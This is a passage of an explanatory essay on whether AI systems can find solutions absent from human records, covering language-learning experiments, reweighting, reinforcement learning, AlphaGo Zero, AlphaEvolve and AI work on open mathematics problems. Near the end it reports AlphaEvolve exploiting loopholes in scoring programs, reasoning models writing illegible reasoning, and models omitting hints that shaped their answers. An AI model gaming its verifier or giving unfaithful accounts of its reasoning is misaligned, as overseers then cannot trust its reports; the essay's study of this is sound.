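One way to test this is with artificial "impossible" languages, which break patterns that all human languages seem to follow. Noam Chomsky and others have argued that language models learn these as easily as real languages, and that we can therefore learn little about human language from the models. In *Mission: Impossible Language Models* (2024), Julie Kallini and colleagues altered English text in several ways and trained a separate small model on each version. In some versions they shuffled the words of each sentence, and in others they moved a verb's ending a fixed number of words to the right. The models learned ordinary English more efficiently than the altered versions, and had the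 most difficulty with random shuffling.

This result agrees with the theory that human languages keep related words close together because memory is limited. Richard Futrell, who developed a mathematical version of that theory, also worked on this study. The linguist Tim Hunter objected that the study didn't compare a rule that counts words with a matching rule that depends on phrases, which is the comparison that matters most to linguists. Imry Ziv and colleagues (2025) then tested more languages and more kinds of alteration, and found that in most cases the model learned the real and altered versions about equally easily.

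Other researchers have limited a model's memory directly. In 1993 Jeffrey Elman trained a small network on sentences with clauses inside other clauses. It failed when it had its full memory from the start, but succeeded when he cleared its memory every few words at first and gradually lengthened the interval. He suggested that children's limited memory might help them in the same way, because they would learn simple patterns first. In 1999 Douglas Rohde and David Plaut ran similar experiments and found no such benefit. Their networks learned well when given the full sentences from the start, and often did worse when they began with simpler input.

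Abishek Thamma and Micha Heilbron (2025) revisited the question with transformers, the type of network behind current language models. A transformer can look back at every earlier word in its input without loss, but they made its memory of those words fade, as a person's does. This improved the model's predictions and grammar when it trained on about as much language as a child hears. It also made the model worse at predicting how long people take to read each word, the opposite of what we would expect if the limit made the model more human.

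These experiments use small models and test mostly grammar. They make it plausible that a memory limit helps when data are scarce, but the limit might make little difference to a model trained on trillions of tokens. A limit that helps someone learn a language also may not help them find a better chemical recipe.

### Reweighting

If someone can specify the reference distribution p, training can aim at p instead of q. The method that Cortes and colleagues analysed multiplies the loss on each example x by the weight

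w(x) = p(x)/q(x)

The q in the average loss then cancels the q in the weight:

Σ q(x)w(x)ℓ(x) = Σ p(x)ℓ(x)

where ℓ(x) is the loss on x. For the 80/20 corpus and an even reference distribution, the weights are 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 for method A and 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 for method B. The weighted loss is lowest when the model gives each method 50%.

Weighting reduces the effective sample size. A common measure of that size is the number of texts divided by the average of w² over the corpus. For the 80/20 split, that average is 1.56, so 1,000 weighted texts are equivalent to about 640 unweighted ones. For the 97/3 split in the first section, they are equivalent to only about 120.

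Reweighting can't restore a method that is missing from the corpus, but the result can still look balanced. Suppose the reference distribution is 40% method A, 40% method B and 20% method C, while the corpus is 80% A, 20% B and has no examples of C. The weights for A and B are 0.5 and 2, but the weight for C would require dividing by zero. The weighted shares of A and B add up to 0.8 instead of 1, so a model trained on them gives A and B half each and C nothing.

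Reweighting alone can't correct a shared error. To give more weight to the 20% of texts with the right answer, someone first has to know which texts those are, and that takes evidence from outside the corpus, such as an experiment.

### Solutions that no document contains

A model may still be able to produce Method C if the corpus contains its parts. Suppose texts describe 1,000 ways to do the first step of a task and 1,000 ways to do the second, and any first step can go with any second step. This gives a million complete methods. Even if 10,000 documents each describe a different one, 99% of the methods appear in no document, although every step appears in at least one. A model that has learned the steps separately can give the undocumented combinations some probability.

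Abreu and colleagues tested this with the same kind of invented facts. Each simulated writer knew one group of facts, and each test question required combining facts from two groups, so no single writer could have answered it. The researchers trained a one-billion-parameter Llama model on six million paragraphs of single facts and 80,000 examples that each combined two facts from the same writer's group.

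The model had learned nearly all the single facts but answered only 34% of the test questions correctly, compared with about 20% for guessing based on which answers were most common. Its accuracy rose steadily with the number of combined examples in the training data, and wording the single facts in more varied ways raised it to 37%. When the model wrote out the intermediate fact before answering, it got more than 60% right.

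A model gets less practice at combining distant subjects if its training record has few examples of people doing so. Writing out the steps helps the model because each step is then something that a writer knew.

These questions specified which two relations to combine, and each had a definite answer. When there are a million possible methods, most combinations may be useless, and the model still gives higher probability to those that resemble recorded methods. Abreu and colleagues also say their framework doesn't cover discovering new skills. If a necessary step is missing from every document, as greasing the sapphire's thread nearly was, recombining the documents can't be relied on to supply it.

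## Search and reinforcement learning beyond the record

If every description of a task omits a necessary step, a system can still find that step by trial and error. The system proposes many solutions, a verifier marks each one right or wrong, and training makes the choices behind the right ones more likely. This can even correct an error many people share, because the verifier's marks don't depend on how common the error is.

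What the system finds still depends on where it starts. Suppose a model solves a problem by method A in 8% of attempts and by method B in 2%, and fails in the other 90%. Developers often penalise a model for moving far from its earlier probabilities m(x), as they do when training on human ratings. Let r(x) be 1 for a correct solution and 0 for a wrong one, and let b be the strength of the penalty. The best model under these rules gives each solution a probability proportional to

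m(x) · e^(r(x)/b)

If e^(1/b) is 100, method A rises to 73%, method B rises to 18%, and failures fall to 8%. The model still uses A four times as often as B. The verifier reduces failures but keeps the record's proportions among the methods that work.

In practice a rare method can do worse than this, because training can reward only the attempts a model makes. A method with a one-in-10,000 chance has about a 0.2% chance of appearing in 16 attempts. If it doesn't appear, rewarding the other methods makes it even rarer.

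### AlphaGo Zero

The board game Go provides an unusually clean test because a program can learn it without seeing any human games. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaGo Zero, which learned by playing against itself.

Its neural network looks at a position and gives a probability p for each move and an estimate v of who will win. Before each move, the program runs 1,600 simulations of how the game might continue, guided by the network. This search produces a better set of move probabilities, π. At the end of the game, the rules determine the result z, which is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Training then adjusts the network to reduce

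(z − v)² − Σ π log p

plus a small penalty on large weights. The first term teaches the network to predict the winner. The second is a cross-entropy like the one in language-model training, but the target is the search's choice of move instead of a human's. The network learns to pick immediately the moves that it previously needed a search to find, which makes the next search stronger.

The program began with random moves. Silver and colleagues mixed random noise into its move probabilities, with a weight of 25%, so that it might try any legal move instead of settling too early on a few. A human corpus isn't guaranteed to cover the options this broadly.

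For comparison, they trained a network of the same design on human games from an online server. After three days of training, this network picked the same move as a professional in 54.3% of positions, while the self-play network did so in 49.0%. Yet the self-play program was beating the human-trained one within 24 hours. After 72 hours it won all 100 games against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, in 2016. (The paper is inconsistent about which network better predicted the winners of professional games. Its text favours the human-trained network, but its table of errors favours the self-play one.)

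The human-trained network played worse than the program trained without human games but predicted human moves better, although their prediction accuracies are surprisingly close. The program trained without human games chose the professional's move in about half of all positions. Some of those moves were probably close to forced. Even so, much of what professionals do seems to come from the game itself, and would probably have arisen even if the history of Go had been different.

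AlphaGo Zero also rediscovered several *joseki*, the standard sequences of corner moves that players memorise. Silver and colleagues list five that are common in professional play: the small avalanche, the knight's move pincer, the 3-3 point pincer, the 5-3 point press, and "attach and draw back". After 47 hours the program's most frequent corner sequence was the 3-3 invasion, another professional favourite, but it later played a new variation more often. Unlike human beginners, who soon learn about ladders (captures that can run across the whole board), the program learned them only late in training.

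A larger version of AlphaGo Zero trained for 40 days and beat AlphaGo Master by 89 games to 11. Master used the same learning method but started from human games, so the result suggests that starting from human games can limit a program. The match doesn't isolate that effect, because Master also used features designed by people.

*How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity* quotes Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked player, as saying after he lost to Master that "not a single human has touched the edge of the truth of Go". The 49% agreement suggests that he was too harsh. But AlphaGo Zero was far stronger than any human, with a rating of 5,185 on a scale where no human has passed 3,900, according to *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*.

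Self-play also leaves blind spots. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a program to find weaknesses in KataGo, a strong Go program that learned by self-play. Their program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo, largely by getting it to form a ring of stones and then surrounding the ring. A strong amateur learned the technique and beat KataGo without a computer's help. Such rings were presumably too rare in KataGo's own games for it to learn how to defend them.

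### Human Go after AlphaGo

Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, examined whether people learned from these programs. They analyzed more than 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021, using only the first 60 moves of each game. For each move, KataGo estimated the player's chance of winning after the actual move and after the move KataGo would have chosen. The quality score is 100 minus the difference in percentage points, so a move that leaves a 47% chance of winning when KataGo's move leaves 50% scores 97.

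Scores changed little for 66 years, then rose sharply after AlphaGo's victory in 2016 and the release of strong programs in 2017. *Computers and chess masters* describes similar research by Choi and colleagues, in which the average move improved by about two percentage points in less than two years, with younger players improving more. It also reports that Go players in the Korean Army, who had no access to the new programs, did not improve significantly, while players with access did. This makes it less likely that something else happening in Go at the time caused the improvement.

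Shin and colleagues also identified the first move in each game that produced a sequence missing from all earlier games in their collection. After 2016–17, players made these novel moves earlier in the game. Before then, novel moves scored 0.61 points lower than other moves, after adjusting for the player and the stage of the game. Afterwards, novel moves improved by 1.11 points and other moves by 0.60, which nearly closed the gap.

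Each game has only one novel move, so over 60 moves, novel moves account directly for only about 3% of the total improvement. They may have mattered more by leading to unfamiliar positions, where old habits were less useful. Shin and colleagues leave open whether novelty caused any of the improvement.

Players could also have memorised the programs' moves. About 40% of human moves matched KataGo's choice, but the other 60% improved as well. Moves 21 to 50 also improved, even though 99% of games had left all known sequences by move 21. Shin and colleagues added 600,000 machine moves to the records from before 2016, so that human copies of those moves would no longer count as novel, and the trend in novelty hardly changed. However, the added moves represent only about 10,000 games at 60 moves each, and players may have studied many others.

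Go programs have changed how people play. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* cites research that replayed 300 years of matches and found that people have agreed with a program like AlphaGo Zero much more often since 2017. A corpus of recent human games therefore contains some of what machines discovered.

### Teaching AlphaZero's chess to grandmasters

A player can copy a machine's move without learning when else to use the idea behind it. AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo Zero, taught itself chess, and researchers have since searched its network for ideas that people could learn.

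AlphaZero never saw a human game, but in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) found many strong correspondences between its internal activity and concepts that human players use. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts that people did not already have.

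They represented a concept as a list of numbers, v, that picks out a pattern in the network's activity. In each position, they compared the line of play that AlphaZero preferred with lines it had considered and rejected. They then looked for the v with the smallest total size such that

v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

at each step, where z⁺ is the network's activity along the preferred line and z⁻ its activity along a rejected one. The resulting v measures something that the preferred plan has more of. When a plan worked by avoiding something, they reversed the inequality.

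Most concepts found this way are useless to a chess player, so Schut and colleagues applied two filters. The first kept a concept only if example positions helped another network play similar positions better. The second kept only concepts containing information that appears in AlphaZero's games but not in human games.

In one example, White's queen and rooks are ready to attack the black king. Most players would continue with a rook capture. AlphaZero instead withdraws the queen and slowly regroups on the other side of the board. This gives Black time to respond, but it is the only plan that keeps White's advantage.

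Four leading grandmasters tried puzzles based on the concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried more puzzles. The 2023 version of the study, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, gives their scores before and after:

| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

All four improved, but each saw only 36 to 48 puzzles over the three phases. If the phases were equal in size, the gains were about five, three, two and one extra puzzles. Practice could account for some of the improvement.

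Schut and colleagues say that the new concepts often combine familiar chess ideas in ways that go against human principles. They suggest that people learn to associate each kind of position with certain ideas and so overlook others. This resembles the fish-oil case, in which the known parts had not been combined.

The first filter kept only concepts that could be taught to another network, so the study can't show how much of AlphaZero's knowledge people could learn. Results from a different chess network give some reason for doubt. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) identified human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy from the network's early layers, but only 50% to 65% from its deeper ones.

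### New solutions or likelier ones

Language models start from human text instead of random moves. Reinforcement learning helps them solve more problems, but researchers disagree about whether it gives them new solutions or makes them more likely to produce ones they could already reach.

The dispute turns on a measure called *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct, averaged over a set of problems. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, the chance for that problem is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. Here is an invented example with two problems:

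| | Before reinforcement learning | After |
|---|---|---|
| Success per attempt, problem 1 | 30% | 90% |
| Success per attempt, problem 2 | 2% | 0% |
| pass@1 | 16% | 45% |
| pass@256 | 99.7% | 50% |

Someone who needs one good answer would prefer the trained model. With 256 attempts and a way to check them, the original model is better, because it can solve both problems.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found this pattern in real models. Trained models did better with a few attempts, but the original *base models* overtook them with many. On one set of science and mathematics problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters led its trained version by about nine percentage points at 128 attempts. In a test of a smaller model on 30 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, both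 versions eventually solved 19, the base model alone solved another four, and the trained model solved none that the base model had missed.

A large k can overstate the base model's ability, though. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses have a 64% chance of including the right one. Yue and colleagues checked some of the hardest cases by hand and found valid reasoning in most of them, but the sample was small. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025), Wen and colleagues counted an attempt only if both the answer and the reasoning were correct. By that measure, the trained model stayed ahead of the base model on two years of AIME problems with up to 1,024 attempts. Another language model judged the reasoning, so this result depends on that model's reliability.

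Longer training on more varied problems can also change the result. *ProRL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025) trained a small model for more than 2,000 steps on mathematics, programming, science and logic puzzles. The trained model solved some kinds of puzzle on which the base model had failed every time. The gains were largest where the base model had been weakest. On some mathematics problems where the base model was already strong, training narrowed the range it could solve, as Yue and colleagues had found.

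*RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) helps explain how a model can start from no successes. It used programming problems that a model failed in all 128 attempts. Rewarding only complete solutions gave the model nothing to learn from, so training first gave partial credit for each test a program passed. The model made little progress for a long time, then rapidly learned to solve nearly all the problems.

A model can also learn to combine skills. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (2025), Yuan and colleagues taught a model invented operations on strings of letters, then rewarded it for correctly applying one operation to the result of another. The model then handled longer chains than it had practised. Neither rewarding it only for single operations nor fine-tuning it on correct examples of pairs had this effect.

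These findings conflict less than they seem to. Training that rewards only complete solutions mostly makes a model do more often what it already does sometimes. Partial credit, or easier problems that build up to harder ones, can lead it to solutions it would almost never have produced before training. The experiments used fairly small models, and companies publish much less about how they train their largest ones. A base model that failed all 128 or 1,024 attempts in a test may still have had a small chance of success.

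### AlphaEvolve and matrix multiplication

A system can also search without retraining the language model. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve (2025) uses language models to generate changes to a program, runs each new version, and scores the result. It keeps a varied collection of good programs and uses them as starting points for more changes.

AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices, or grids of numbers, with 48 multiplications. It works for complex numbers, which include the square root of −1. The school method takes 64 multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2×2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight, and using it twice handles the 4×4 case with 49.

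Saving one multiplication matters because the method can be nested. A 1,024×1,024 matrix can be divided into a 4×4 grid of smaller matrices, and each of those can be divided the same way, for five levels in total. Using 48 multiplications instead of 49 at each level reduces the total from 49⁵ (about 282 million) to 48⁵ (about 255 million), or by about 10%.

DeepMind presented this as the first improvement on Strassen's method in this setting for 56 years. Readers soon pointed out that Abraham Waksman had published a method in 1970 that needs only 46 multiplications. His method assumes that a × b equals b × a, which is true of numbers but not of matrices, so it can't be nested as Strassen's can. DeepMind's claim therefore holds for methods that can be nested. Later in 2025 the mathematicians Jean-Guillaume Dumas, Clément Pernet and Alexandre Sedoglavic published a method with 48 multiplications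 that doesn't need complex numbers.

The problem is well suited to this kind of search because anyone can check such a method by multiplying out its 48 products and comparing the result with the definition. DeepMind also tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 other mathematical problems. It matched the best known result on about 75% of them and improved on it in about 20%. The matches are weak evidence of independent discovery, because the underlying language models' training data probably included many of the known solutions.

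### Open problems in mathematics

A model's answer is harder to judge when it is a written proof. *First Proof* (2026) is a set of ten research questions that mathematicians had answered in their own work without yet publishing the answers, so a model could not simply have memorised them. Barkeshli and colleagues report that AI systems solved most of the questions within a week of their release. One system, Google DeepMind's Aletheia, solved six according to most of the experts who assessed its answers, though they disagreed about one of these.

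Problems listed as open present a different difficulty, because someone may already have solved them. The mathematician Thomas Bloom runs a website that lists more than 1,000 problems posed by Paul Erdős. In October 2025 an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten problems marked as open. Bloom replied that "open" on his site meant only that he didn't know of a solution, and that GPT-5 had found existing papers he had missed. Finding the papers was useful, but the solutions came from the human record.

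Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) tested 700 of the site's open problems in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*. A model proposed solutions and a program discarded the ones that looked wrong. Experts then graded 200 of the rest:

| Experts' judgement | Solutions |
|---|---|
| Fundamentally flawed | 137 |
| Correct, but did not answer the question Erdős meant | 50 |
| Correct and answered the question | 13 |

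The 50 in the middle row mostly exploited a loose or mistaken wording of the problem. Of the 13 problems in the last row, eight already had solutions in the literature, and the solutions to the other five seemed to be new. Feng and colleagues concluded that these problems had stayed open because few people had worked on them, rather than because they were hard. They also warned that a model may reproduce an argument from its training data without anyone recognising the source, which makes it difficult to tell whether a correct proof uses a new method.

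In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Many come with proofs in Lean, which a program can check. OpenAI said that results without such a proof could contain errors. At one day per manuscript, a specialist would need about three working years to read them all, and longer to compare their methods with earlier work.

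### What people still supply

DeepMind (2017) described AlphaGo Zero as "no longer constrained by the limits of human knowledge". The program learned without human games, but people chose Go as the problem and built in knowledge of the game. Silver and colleagues list this knowledge as the rules, a scoring system that can judge unfinished positions, a network suited to a square grid, and the fact that rotating or reflecting the board doesn't change the game.

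Language models also depend on people for their starting point. A Go position offers at most 362 choices, including passing, and every finished game has a winner, so a program can learn something even from random play. A language model chooses each token from tens of thousands, and random tokens would practically never form a correct proof. Pretraining on human text makes success common enough for the model to learn from rewards, but the model then begins its search with habits learned from that text.

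In mathematics, people have supplied the notation too, since proofs in Lean mostly use Mathlib's definitions. Barkeshli and colleagues propose that an autonomous mathematical discoverer must, among other things, come up with its own definitions and theorems and select the few that are interesting. Some systems already write their own exercises. *Absolute Zero* (2025), for instance, describes a model that learned from programming tasks it invented, while a program checked the answers. Its designers still chose the programming language and the kinds of task.

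People usually build the verifier as well, and a search can exploit mistakes in it. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), Bogdan Georgiev, Javier Gómez-Serrano, Terence Tao and Adam Wagner describe using AlphaEvolve on 67 problems. AlphaEvolve sometimes got a high score through a loophole in the scoring program without solving the problem, and the researchers had to close these loopholes. A more intensive search is more likely to find such loopholes.

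Most practical problems have no verifier as good as the rules of Go. Running a piece of code doesn't show whether it will be easy to maintain in five years. Testing a new crystal requires a laboratory experiment, which takes much longer than a simulated game. Search therefore removes the record's bias most effectively where checking is fast and complete. Elsewhere, developers often use human or model judges, which can bring back the preference for familiar answers.

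### Solutions that are hard to read

People tend to keep and pass on solutions they can understand, so the human record underrepresents correct solutions that are hard to understand. A verifier that checks only the result doesn't filter these out. For example, it would accept the 549-move chess mate, which is correct even though nobody can explain it.

Mathematics already has proofs like this. In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek proved that the whole numbers from 1 to 7,824 can be coloured with two colours so that no three numbers of the same colour satisfy a² + b² = c², but that this is impossible for the numbers from 1 to 7,825. The computer-generated proof took up about 200 terabytes. Another program can check it, but no person could read it, and it gives no intuitive reason why the limit falls there. If many theorems have no short proof, as the work on compressible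 mathematics suggests, a stronger search will produce more proofs of this kind.

If Lean accepts a proof, the conclusion almost certainly follows from the axioms, even if no one can read the proof. Someone still has to confirm that the formal statement means what people think it means. This takes much less work than checking the proof, but the 50 misdirected Erdős solutions failed at this step.

The written reasoning that models produce before they answer has no such safeguard. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024), Kirchner, Chen and colleagues trained models on school mathematics problems, rewarding only correct answers. The solutions became harder to follow, and people checking them under time pressure made nearly twice as many mistakes. Training the model to produce solutions that a weaker model could check made the solutions easier for people to follow but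 somewhat less accurate.

DeepSeek (2025) trained R1-Zero by reinforcement learning without first showing it human-written reasoning. The model's score on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 71.0%, but its reasoning was often hard to read and mixed several languages. For the next version, DeepSeek added a reward for sticking to one language, which slightly reduced performance.

In *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (2025), Jose examined 14 reasoning models. Many of them wrote passages that neither people nor other models could follow, then gave a clear answer. When Jose made one model answer using only the readable parts of its reasoning, its accuracy fell by 53%, so the unreadable parts seem to have helped. But across repeated attempts at the same question, less readable reasoning was not more accurate. At least some of the unreadable text may therefore be a side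 effect of training rather than a better way to reason.

Readable reasoning can also omit what influenced the answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) added hints to questions and examined cases where the hint changed a model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of those cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. A person reading an explanation that omits the hint would get a plausible account of the solution without learning where it came from. If that explanation enters a corpus, the next model trained on it will learn from the incomplete account.
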